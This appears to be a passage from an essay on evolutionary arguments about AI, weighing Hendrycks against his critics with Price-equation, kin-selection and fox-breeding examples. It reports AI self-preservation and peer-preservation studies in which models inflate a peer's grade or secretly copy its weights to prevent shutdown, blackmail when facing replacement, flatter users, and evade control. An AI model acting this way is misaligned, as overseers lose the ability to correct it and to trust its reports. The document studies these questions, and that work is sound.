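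The choice of unit can also change what a theory predicts. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao model human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. They define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage, such as a model family, is a set of individuals that share an inherited policy. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. By their definition of an individual, a company that replaces a model with one ten times as large has multiplied its population by ten, although it still has only one model.

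It also matters whether these individuals act separately. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds and the rule in 20%, and a copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no successors. A single copy is most likely to leave successors if it always chooses the task. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out in the first round that rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% the rule.

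Mixing choices protects the lineage only because its copies choose independently. If they all made the same choice each round, they would sooner or later all be wrong at once. Copies of one model share their weights and may well behave alike, so counting 10,000 copies as 10,000 independent individuals could lead someone to predict caution that selection would not produce.

### The Price equation

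Hendrycks supports his broad notion of retention with an equation named after George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory around 1970. It describes how the average of a trait changes from one round to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

For each system in the population, *z* is the value of a measurable trait, such as how often the system acts without asking permission, and *w* is the system's fitness, meaning the number of successors it has in the next round. A bar marks the average over the population, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait. Δ*z*, without the bar, is the average trait value of a system's successors minus the system's own value. E also denotes an average over the population.

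Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, the average of (*w* − *w̄*)(*z* − *z̄*). It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to have more successors, and zero if there is no such tendency. The first term of the equation is therefore the effect of selection. The second term is the effect of changes from one version to the next, such as those made when developers retrain a system.

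The equation follows from arithmetic. The next round's average is the average of *z* + Δ*z*, with each system weighted by its number of successors. Subtracting the old average gives the equation's two terms.

Natural selection can be defined without mentioning genes, so Hendrycks is right that it does not depend on biological reproduction. But someone still has to decide which new systems count as successors of which old ones. If a developer trains a model on text that three older models wrote, each older model might count as a third of a parent, and a different rule would give them different fitness values.

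The second term also shows why retention matters. If developers design every new system without regard to the one it replaces, successful systems have many successors, but those successors resemble them no more than they resemble any other system. The second term then cancels the first, and selection has no lasting effect.

When the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the first term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average, so selection raises average fitness faster when systems differ more in fitness. Hendrycks cites a related result, Fisher's fundamental theorem, when he argues that variety helps a population adapt. However, the Price equation holds for any population whose successors can be matched to predecessors, whether selection is strong, weak or absent, so we cannot infer from it how strong selection on AI is.

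### An illustration with correction

Suppose half the systems in a population ask permission before they act and have a fitness of 1.0. The other half act without asking and have a fitness of 1.2, perhaps because customers dislike interruptions. Let *z* be 0 for systems that ask and 1 for systems that don't, so that the mean, *z̄*, is the share that act without asking.

Average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise of about 0.045, so the second type makes up 54.5% of the population after one round and about 86% after ten.

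Now suppose that in each round developers find some of the second type's new copies and retrain them to ask permission. If they correct 8.3% of those copies, the second term of the Price equation is −0.045 and the second type's share stays at one half. If they correct 5%, the share rises to 70% and stays there. Each additional percentage point of correction lowers the final share by six points, and if developers correct more than 16.7% of the copies, the second type dies out.

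The kind of correction also matters. If developers only switch off 8.3% of the copies without replacing them, the second type still has an effective fitness of 1.1. It reaches 72% after ten rounds and eventually takes over almost completely. Retraining works better because it also adds copies of the first type.

Lewontin's conditions hold at the start of all these cases, including those in which the second type vanishes. So Hendrycks can be right that natural selection applies to AI while his critics are right that people can keep an unwanted trait rare. They need to settle how large the trait's advantage is and how much of that advantage correction removes. If the second type's fitness were 1.4 instead of 1.2, for example, developers would have to correct nearly 29% of the copies each round to eliminate it.

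### From paradigmatic to marginal cases

Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they object that these conditions are minimal, so a process can meet them and still have little in common with the evolution of wild animals. Their argument uses the idea of Darwinian spaces, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith developed in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Paradigmatic cases of natural selection have many small variations, reliable inheritance and a fairly smooth path from worse designs to better ones.

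Marginal cases of natural selection lack some features of paradigmatic ones. Most computer viruses multiply without mutating. Empires grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced. No sharp line separates marginal from paradigmatic cases, and AI can be closer to the paradigm in some respects than in others.

Copying is one of the harder dimensions to judge. Selection needs copying accurate enough to preserve successful features but imperfect enough to supply new ones. Cells with a nucleus generally make no more than one error per ten billion units of DNA copied in each generation. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and a random error in a model's weights would be unlikely to improve it. Variation comes mainly from people and programs deliberately changing the weights or the surrounding software. Inheritance is therefore very reliable between a model and its fine-tuned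 versions, but much less reliable between a model and a redesigned successor.

Boudry and Friederich expect AI to advance partly by large leaps, in which designers discard a system and build another from scratch. An animal species cannot do this, since each generation has to survive with a body much like its parents'. The leaps Boudry and Friederich describe fit the largest models better than agent software. *DarwinX*, for example, makes small edits and keeps the ones that help, which is close to the paradigm case of natural selection.

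They also point out that AI developers borrow heavily from each other. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, so the lineages of different species stay separate after they split. A company can take an idea from a rival's product, and open publication makes this easier. They argue that natural selection weakens as such borrowing mixes the lineages. They acknowledge, however, that bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria. Resistance to antibiotics often spreads this way. Borrowing makes it difficult to treat a whole AI system as the thing that evolves, but a single useful technique can still spread through many systems, as a resistance gene does through bacteria.

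The number of competing lineages matters because chance has more influence in small populations. Only a few companies train the largest models, and a lawsuit or a bad investment could end one of these lineages however good its models are. There are far more fine-tuned models and harnesses, so bad luck for a few of them has less effect on the overall trend.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change before they make it, so new variants are not random. People also use foresight when they decide which systems to release and which to abandon, and Boudry and Friederich consider this more important. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

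They infer from this that AI evolution is a marginal case, more like the breeding of domestic animals than evolution in the wild. They argue that Hendrycks starts with Lewontin's broad definition but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. This criticism is fair, because Lewontin's conditions alone do not imply any particular trait. But whether AI evolution is a marginal case depends on which unit is being classified. The largest models are marginal on nearly every dimension, while agent software is closer to a paradigmatic case on every dimension except foresight.

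A marginal case of natural selection can still be fast or harmful, because "marginal" describes only how closely a process resembles the standard examples. Empires are a marginal case, but their neighbours still had reason to worry about which ones grew.

### Whether foresight weakens selection or speeds it up

A model from November 2026 makes it possible to separate two effects of foresight. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, again imagine lineages whose copies choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any round. Let *p* be the chance that the first action succeeds and *f* the fraction of copies that choose it. A lineage grows fastest when *f* equals *p*. For any other *f*, its loss of growth per generation is

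*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

At first *p* is 0.4, and nearly all the copies behave in the way best suited to that value. Then the environment changes and *p* becomes 0.6. One copy in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the way best suited to the new value. The formula gives a loss of about 0.08 for the others, so they grow roughly 8% less per generation than the adapted lineage.

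Lo and Zhao compare three ways the population can adapt. In Darwinian evolution, lineages never change their behaviour, so the population adapts only as the better lineage becomes more common. In Lamarckian evolution, the worse lineage also learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap in behaviour each generation, and its successors inherit the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, the worse lineage first produces variants of itself, each of which closes a random portion of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

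In the model, Darwinian evolution takes about 145 generations to cut the loss of growth to 1% of its initial value. Lamarckian evolution takes about 22, and agent-directed evolution takes about 6.2 with one variant per generation or 3.9 with ten. Darwinian evolution is so slow mainly because the better lineage starts out rare. If that lineage were absent, learning could still reach the new behaviour, but Darwinian evolution never would, because the model contains no mutation.

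In the model, foresight speeds up adaptation but reduces the role of selection. As the second lineage learns, the two lineages become more alike, which leaves fewer differences for selection to act on. In the Price equation, the first term shrinks and the second accounts for most of the change. This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that directed change is less Darwinian. But AI could also change much faster than blind selection would allow, so a marginal case may leave people less time to respond.

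The ranking depends on how well the second lineage learns. If it closes only 1% of the gap each generation, Lamarckian evolution needs 223 generations and is slower than Darwinian evolution. The model also favors foresight, because it assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that only the distance is uncertain, whereas real engineers sometimes make things worse.

Lo and Zhao relax part of this by giving the evaluator a wrong target. The agent then approaches the wrong behaviour just as quickly, and producing more variants gets it there sooner. Its score keeps improving, but some growth is still lost. The population can still recover, because the lineage with the best behaviour keeps leaving more successors. But if the wrong target is close to the right one, this advantage is small and recovery can be extremely slow.

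In their interpretation, selection helps people who have set a bad test. The same mathematics also allows a less welcome interpretation. Suppose developers train agents to ask permission, but customers reward agents that don't, and a few such agents already exist. The behaviour the developers want then takes the place of the wrong target in the model, and selection slowly undoes their training. So selection still matters, despite designers' foresight, whenever the behaviour they aim for differs from the behaviour that spreads.

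*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also gives design and selection separate roles. Biologists often model evolution as a random walk over a fitness landscape. The paper instead models it as a directed walk along an infinite tree of possible programs, in which each program determines what successors it can have. In this model, people control fitness by deciding which programs receive computing power. An AI system could therefore design its own successors without controlling how many of them run.

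### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks's paper for lacking mathematical work of this kind. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2023, he complained that the paper relied on verbal arguments for such an extreme conclusion, although evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models. He asked for a model that included two simple assumptions.

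His first point was that people will, at least for a while, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. He doubted that most people want ruthless ones, since few employers look for ruthless assistants. His second point was that people can use principal-agent contracts, which give a worker a reason to do what the employer wants. He suggested that if AI systems are indifferent to risk, such contracts might get the best possible result. If they dislike risk, he thought, they will shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work, and if they shirk altogether, people might stop investing in them.

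The coevolution model largely meets the first request. In it, an AI individual can spend all its resources on multiplying or use some of them to serve people. Occasionally a shared failure, such as a fault in their common weights, hits every member of a lineage, and people can help some of them recover. People can also reward individuals in normal times. Lo and Zhao work out the amount of helpful behaviour that selection favours.

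Depending on people is not enough to make machines helpful. If people restore helpful and unhelpful systems equally often, selection favours systems that don't help at all, because they share the benefits of a thriving human population without using resources to support it. This weakens Butler's idea that machines would treat people well while they still needed them. But if people reward helpful systems accurately and generously enough to make up for the resources they use in helping, selection favours complete helpfulness. When people judge correctly 90% of the time and helping uses 10% of a system's total resources, a reward equal to 12.5% of its total resources is enough.

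Without such rewards, people's help after failures has a limited effect. Suppose a shared failure occurs in 2% of generations and helping still carries a 10% penalty. Under Lo and Zhao's formulas, selection favours behaving helpfully at most 20% of the time, even if people never misjudge a system. That share falls to zero if people judge correctly less than about 86% of the time or if, even with perfect judgement, a lineage's own ability to recover exceeds about a fifth of what people can provide.

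Cowen's hope that AI will evolve to please people therefore holds only under some conditions, and the model does not establish whether those conditions exist in reality. The model also reduces a complicated world to a choice between two actions and assumes that unhelpful systems harm people. It is useful because it identifies quantities that someone could try to measure, such as how accurately people tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones.

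The request for contracts has been met less fully. Rewards in the coevolution model resemble payment by results, but the AI individuals do not weigh an offer and decide how hard to work. They follow an inherited policy, and rewards change only how many successors they have. The models are relevant, though, to Cowen's question of whether AI systems are indifferent to risk. In the example of the task and the rule, the lineage that grows fastest gives up some average success to avoid being wiped out, much as a cautious investor gives up some return. However, Brennan and colleagues derive this for whole lineages exposed to the same danger, and a single agent in such a lineage need not dislike risk when offered a contract.

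## Whether selection makes machines selfish

Cowen doubted that many people want ruthless machines. Hendrycks thinks selection could produce them anyway, as it has produced ruthless animals. His second premise is that selection favours selfish behaviour, and much of his argument depends on what he means by "selfish".

### What counts as selfish

In his lecture slides, Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour rather than intent, and he includes nepotism, which is helping one's relatives to spread at the expense of others. In one of his examples, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, and then have their own cubs with the mother. About a quarter of cub deaths happen this way. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon become rare, because its carriers would have fewer offspring.

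The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle and other grazing animals, spreads by infecting an ant and making it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. The fluke counts as selfish even though it doesn't know what an ant is.

Hendrycks also gives the example of an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without work. He calls this "often selfish behavior without any intent" and notes that the AI may not even know what a human is. By this standard, alarm clocks are selfish too, because cheap ones put the "knockers-up" out of business, whom workers in British industrial towns used to pay to tap on their bedroom windows before the early shift. But the clocks would have sold just as well if every knocker-up had already retired on a good pension, whereas a lion gains from a rival's cubs only if they die.

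An AI that takes over a job is more like the clock. We can call it selfish because somebody lost out, but that gives us no reason to expect it to deceive its owner. Hendrycks's argument needs cases in which a system spreads because it acts against people. He offers some, such as a program that is hard to remove because a company's daily operations depend on it, or one that begs people not to turn it off.

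### Fewer constraints, more options

Hendrycks expects such cases mainly because of side-constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue its goal. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The two agents may behave identically on most days, but the second can break the law when doing so would help and nobody would notice. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better, and that companies will adopt them to keep up with rivals.

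Suppose a company's agent can earn $10,000 by breaking a rule, but if the authorities find out, the company loses the money and pays a $50,000 fine. With a 10% chance of discovery, breaking the rule earns $4,000 on average. With a 20% chance, it loses $2,000 on average, so an agent that knew the odds would obey. An agent willing to break the rule therefore does as well as a law-abiding one when breaking it would lose money, and better when it would make money.

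This works only if the agent judges the odds correctly. If it believes the chance of discovery is 10% when it is really 20%, it loses an average of $2,000 each time it breaks the rule. An agent that never breaks the rule cannot make this mistake.

A more capable agent may also fail to spread. People often choose to deal with someone because of what that person won't do, and a customer might share her bank details only with an agent that cannot lie to her. Constraints can therefore attract business if customers can tell which agents have them. This is difficult with neural networks, because researchers understand only parts of what the networks have learned. Hendrycks's argument is strongest when outsiders can't inspect the agent, and the company that chooses it keeps the profits while other people bear the harm.

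### Helping relatives

Biologists call a behaviour altruism, whatever the motive, if it reduces the helper's reproduction and increases another's. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. In some bacteria that grow in chains, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks examines the ways altruism can evolve and argues that they would lead AI systems to help each other, but not people.

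The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. It is 1 for an identical twin, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/8 for a first cousin and 0 for a stranger.

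A gazelle that cries out when it sees a lion warns other gazelles but draws the lion's attention. Suppose the cry reduces the caller's offspring by 0.1 on average and increases those of each gazelle that hears it by 0.3. If one sister hears, *rb* is 0.15, which exceeds 0.1, so a gene for crying out can spread. If one cousin hears, *rb* is 0.0375, and selection works against the gene. Four cousins bring the total back to 0.15, but strangers add nothing, however many hear.

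Hendrycks's paper states this condition backwards, as if kin selection worked when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness, although his slides state it correctly. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because a person carries no copy of an AI's weights. This makes *r* zero, so kin selection doesn't favor AIs that help people, however large the benefit.

He also remarks that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. But Hamilton's *r* does not measure overall resemblance. We share much of our DNA with both cows and dogs, and kin selection doesn't favour kindness to either, yet people treat dogs far better. Zero relatedness therefore means that any kindness must have another source, not that cruelty will follow.

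Between identical copies of an AI, *r* is 1, so Hamilton's rule becomes *b* > *c*. Selection could favour an agent that gives up an hour of computing time if this helps its copy propagate more than the agent itself would have in that hour. Hendrycks therefore expects AI systems to be nepotistic. But helping a copy counts as a benefit only if it leads to more copies. If a company decides how many copies to run according to how well they work, an agent that covers up for a failing copy may make the company less willing to run either of them, and selection would then work against nepotism.

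### Returning favours

Unrelated individuals can also gain by helping each other in turn, which biologists call direct reciprocity. Suppose that in each round two partners can each pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, and that after each round they have a chance *w* of meeting again. If both always help, they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, so each gets (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat takes *b* in the first round without giving anything, and then gets nothing, because the partner stops helping. Helping pays better than cheating if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to

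*w* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose a person inspects machine parts for an AI agent that has no hands. Each inspection is worth $40 to the agent, which repays the person with work that uses $10 of computing time. The ratio of cost to benefit, *c*/*b*, is 0.25, so the agent does better by keeping its side of the bargain if the chance of dealing with the person again is above 25%.

Now suppose another AI, with a robot arm, offers the same inspection for $12. If the agent cheats the person, it loses only the $12 it pays for each later inspection. The benefit of keeping the person's cooperation falls from $40 to $12, so the chance of meeting again must exceed 83% for honesty to be the better choice. If the other AI charges $8, the chance would have to exceed 125%, which is impossible, so the agent does better to cheat the person once and use the other AI from then on.

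The person could respond by accepting work that uses only $5 of computing time, which lowers the threshold to 62.5%. Cooperation with people can therefore survive cheap competition from other AIs, but people get less from it, much as a cheap machine limited what the translator could charge.

Hendrycks expects even this to stop once AI systems are far more capable than people. He compares us to ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because ravens have little to offer. But unlike ravens, people have something to offer as long as they control the electricity and the chips. They can keep an AI running, which is not something another AI could sell it for $8. People's bargaining position therefore depends on what they control as well as how capable they are.

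In indirect reciprocity, individuals help because a good reputation leads others to help them. Roughly the same calculation applies, with *w* replaced by the chance that the next partner has heard how the individual behaved. Indirect reciprocity could protect people even if they had nothing to offer, provided that AI systems judged each other partly by how they treated people. Most of us would distrust a man who kicks his dog, although the dog can't do much for us or for him. But AI systems might have better evidence about each other, such as records of past dealings between AIs, and then how a system treated people would matter little. Hendrycks expects reciprocity to develop among AI systems and leave people out.

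### Groups and moral reasoning

Altruism can also spread because groups with more altruists do better than other groups. For example, one group of ten might have eight helpers and two freeloaders, and another might have two helpers and eight freeloaders. In the first group, each helper leaves 20 successors and each freeloader leaves 25, because freeloaders receive help without giving any. In the second group, where members receive less help, the numbers are 8 and 10. The helpers' share falls in both groups, from 80% to 76% and from 20% to 17%. But the first group grows so much faster that helpers rise from 50% to 57.5% of the whole population. If the groups never mixed or split, however, freeloaders would eventually take over in both.

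Darwin thought that tribes whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat other tribes. Hendrycks replies that a group of AIs and people would do no better than a group of AIs alone, unless the people added something. At present, people do add something. A company whose agents mislead its own engineers will probably fall behind one whose agents don't, but only while the engineers' work matters to the result. Hendrycks also warns that group selection encourages hostility between groups. Chimpanzees cooperate with their own troop but attack others, and AI systems might come to see people as another troop.

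Some people hope that highly intelligent machines will discover on their own that harming people is wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people gradually extended their moral concern from family and tribe to other nations and races, and machines might continue this progress. Hendrycks objects that this hope depends on three assumptions: there are moral truths that reasoning can discover, these truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and AIs will act on them.

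Hendrycks considers several moral theories to show that the second condition could fail. A utilitarian AI, which aims for the greatest total pleasure, might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. A Kantian AI, which respects every being that can reason, would not kill us or lie to us, but it would not necessarily care whether our lives went well. John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it. Hendrycks observes that people who try this rarely consider that they might turn out to be cows, and that AIs might leave us out in the same way.

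These examples show that we can't rely on moral reasoning to protect us. But they leave open whether selection would remove moral machines, which depends on how much their principles put them at a disadvantage and whether customers value those principles. Hendrycks places more hope in rewards and punishments, in something like an artificial conscience, and in alliances of cooperative AIs that restrain selfish ones.

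### Selfish genes and selfish individuals

Boudry and Friederich warn that calling genes selfish can mislead, because the word then means something very different from ordinary selfishness, which is the kind that worries Hendrycks. When biologists call genes selfish, following Richard Dawkins, they mean that natural selection favours genes whose effects lead to more copies of them. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but its genes are "selfish" because the sting protects the queen and the bee's sisters, which carry many of the same genes. Hendrycks uses the same example and says that he often looks at it at the level of genes, which he calls the information-centred view. He therefore describes AI systems as selfish if they are altruistic towards each other but not towards people.

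Boudry and Friederich reply that genes are selfish in this sense in tame animals too. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them, and it adds nothing to say that the dog's genes cunningly manipulate breeders by giving it those ears. Selfish genes can build altruistic individuals, so we can't infer how a machine will treat people from its design's success at spreading.

This objection defeats any argument that infers selfish machines directly from selfish replicators. But Hendrycks can drop the word "selfish" and ask which ways of treating people help an AI's design to spread. The bee's sacrifice is not a reassuring example, because it benefits the bee's relatives and people are not related to AIs. The spaniel is more encouraging, because it is friendly to people, who aren't its relatives either. Friendliness spread among spaniels because breeders selected for it, and whether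 developers can keep doing the same for AI is a separate question.

Boudry and Friederich use "selfish" in a more familiar sense for AI systems that understand their own situation. Such a system is selfish if one of its unconditional goals is to continue existing, and perhaps to reproduce, whatever its designers want. Selection need not favour this kind of selfishness. A model that helps engineers build its successor and then lets them shut it down may pass on more of its design than one that sabotages their work. Hendrycks agrees that selfishness in his sense does not always involve self-preservation or seeking power, since an agent may spread its information better by giving up resources or even sacrificing itself. So even if premise 2 is true, it doesn't follow that machines will resist being shut down.

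The two sides disagree less about animals than about machines. Cooperation is common in nature, from ant colonies to human societies. Even so, in a summary of the paper for general readers, Boudry, like Hendrycks, describes ruthless competition as the default and altruism as something that evolves under certain conditions. He disputes that this default applies when people do the selecting.

### Being useful and seeming useful

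If people multiply the systems that serve them best, selection can favor helpfulness over every other trait. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to displace the others, generation after generation. Boudry adds that companies rush to correct chatbots that do something dangerous, such as encouraging suicide, and that some chatbots have become so cautious that customers find them boring.

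Hendrycks replies that a system can also spread by merely appearing useful. People who try to train a model to give true answers can reward only the answers they believe are true. If they are wrong, the model learns to repeat their mistake. This can produce sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

Students might have a choice between a tutoring program that points out their mistakes and one that mostly praises them. If they choose the second because it makes them feel cleverer, it spreads even though they learn less from it. Their exam results might reveal this, but only months later, and students fail exams for many other reasons. By contrast, a user who asks for a spreadsheet finds out almost at once whether it works. Users' choices therefore favour real helpfulness more strongly where people can check the results than where they have to trust the advice.

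Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. But they note that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good objection to the idea that selection turns machines into schemers, but deception can also arise without planning. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which raise the chicks as their own. Cuckoo eggs came to resemble the host's without any cuckoo planning it, because eggs that looked slightly more like the host's were more likely to survive. Flattery could increase in the same way, starting from small differences in how agreeable models are.

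Boudry and Friederich also argue that for this to be a Darwinian process, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers successfully selecting against it. That may be unlikely for a trait everyone dislikes, but it is more likely for flattery, which customers often enjoy.

### Whether AI systems favour each other

Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will favour their own kind is easier to test than most of his claims. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Laurito and colleagues examined how language models choose between texts written by people and by models. They used descriptions of 109 products, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, with one version of each by a person and one by each of five language models. The same five models then chose between the human version and a machine-written one, seeing each pair in both orders.

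The models preferred machine-written text much more strongly than people did. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Laurito and colleagues warn that if AI agents make economic decisions, they may discriminate against people in general.

This could be nepotism or just a shared taste. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used 21,828 of the recorded choices to test whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models. When judging products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over the human version 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no advantage. The experiment would very probably have detected a preference of five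 points, but it could easily have missed one of three points or less.

An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), which Żatuchin analysed in the same way, did show a preference of about 15 points. But the models in that experiment were using two texts to answer questions, and a text that a model had written repeated information the model already had. The model may have chosen the text for that reason.

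Kin selection would favour models that help their own lineage against rival lineages. A general preference for machine-written text doesn't do this, and choosing a product doesn't copy the model that described it. The preference could still help AI spread at people's expense, because sellers who noticed it would replace their copywriters with language models. But any seller can have a model rewrite a description, so the people most at risk are those who write descriptions for a living.

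Researchers have also tested whether models protect other AI systems from being shut down. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang makes this the third stage in a scheme for organising such findings, after models that resist changes to their own preferences and agents that resort to blackmail when threatened with replacement. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated experiments by Potter and colleagues (2026). In one scenario, a model had to grade another agent's financial results. The results deserved the lowest grade, which would trigger the agent's shutdown, so the researchers could see whether the model inflated the grade. In another, the model had to delete files from the server that stored the agent's weights, and could secretly move the weights to safety instead.

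The replication covered five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, models protected an agent more often if records described it as a good colleague. The exact rates are less certain. The rates for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when they reran it.

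The replication then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, AI agents did not receive significantly more or less protection than people. Samples this small could have missed a modest difference, but the result gives no sign of special loyalty to AI. Nepotistic models should protect close copies of themselves most and people least. These models behaved more like people who cover for a colleague they get on with, which they may have learned from human writing.

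Even if nepotism did not produce this behaviour, selection could still act on it. If some models were more protective of other agents, and people shut down fewer systems as a result, those models could become more common. Selection could also make the behaviour rarer without anyone intending it. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to protect other agents less, though the decline was uneven. If customers prefer the larger models because they are more capable, the less protective ones will spread.

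## Whether human selection keeps machines tame

Premise 3 of the argument is that human choices will not keep selfish systems from spreading, at least not for long. The main objection is that people have kept selfishness in check among dogs for thousands of years and might do the same with machines. But a breeder who wants friendly dogs can choose friendly parents, while customers who choose a more capable Qwen model are not trying to change how it treats other agents.

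### Domestication and tameness

Boudry and Friederich note that domestication, in the sense of human control over reproduction, comes in degrees. House cats are partly domesticated at best, since most choose their own mates.

Tameness concerns how an animal behaves around people, and it can occur without domestication. Working elephants in Asia carry logs and riders, but for centuries people caught most of them in the wild instead of breeding them. Spanish fighting bulls are domesticated but not tame, because their breeders keep careful pedigrees and choose the parents partly for aggression.

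AI systems are domesticated at present, since people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that an army could use the same control to breed the most lethal weapons it can. They argue that human control lets people choose the outcome, not that the outcome will be gentle.

They draw support from the order in which Darwin presented his theory. He began with methodical selection, in which a breeder tries to produce a particular kind of animal. He then described unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals and change the breed over time without planning to. He turned last to nature, where nobody chooses. "Man selects only for his own good," he wrote, while nature selects for the good of the creature itself. Most people who choose an AI product resemble Darwin's unconscious breeders, because they keep using what suits them without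 thinking about how their choices will affect next year's models.

Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix to his paper, because Lewontin's conditions hold for both. Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of dogs. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, though others have bred dogs to fight. People often kill a dog that bites, or at least refuse to breed from it.

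### The Siberian foxes

The best-known test of how far such breeding can go began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Fur farmers had controlled the breeding of these foxes' ancestors for decades, but most of the foxes still fled from people or tried to bite them.

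The researchers tested the pups by offering them food and trying to stroke them. They did not train the foxes, because they wanted to select for inherited differences. They usually bred from only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They classed the friendliest pups, which whimpered for attention and licked people's hands, as "elite". Elite pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth. By the late 1990s, after some 45,000 foxes, the share was 70% to 80%. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more aggressive.

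Popular accounts add that the tame foxes developed floppy ears, white patches and curly tails, although nobody had selected for these. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) challenged this claim in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Foxes there already had white patches, and photographs from the 1920s show some that were friendly to people. Belyaev therefore did not start with wild animals, and his experiment is weak evidence that tameness brings a set of other traits with it. The criticism does not undermine the finding that his foxes became friendlier.

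The foxes are encouraging for anyone who hopes to breed tame machines, since selection worked within a human lifetime and without any knowledge of the genes involved. However, the researchers could measure the behaviour they wanted directly and reject at least four-fifths of the candidates. They also only needed the foxes to be friendly when a person was near. An AI agent may work for hours without a person watching, so its good behaviour during tests is less reassuring.

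### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *PNAS* that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring, because breeding itself could weaken the breeder's control. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that they still consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe than the ecosystem scenario.

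A caption in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains why. Farmers select cows for milk, and a cow that gives more milk is no better at opening gates or choosing her own mate. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control cows largely because cows have less of it. Under the Price equation, a tendency to evade control spreads if it covaries positively with fitness, and among cows bred for milk that covariance is about zero. If abler AI systems are also better at evading control, developers who select for ability will also select for evasion, even if they don't mean to.

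Boudry disputes the link in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He writes that people have been selecting chess programs for greater ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. Quillette published a shorter version of his essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and *PNAS* published a condensed one in July as a commentary.

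Chess programs show that ability need not bring an inclination to escape. But they are a poor test of whether it brings the means, because nothing a program learns about chess would help it get out of a computer. Customers also pay for agents that write software and look for security holes, and those skills would help an agent get past its developer's barriers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore have a good case that selection for intelligence makes control harder if a system ever resists it, but a weaker case that intelligence alone will make a system resist.

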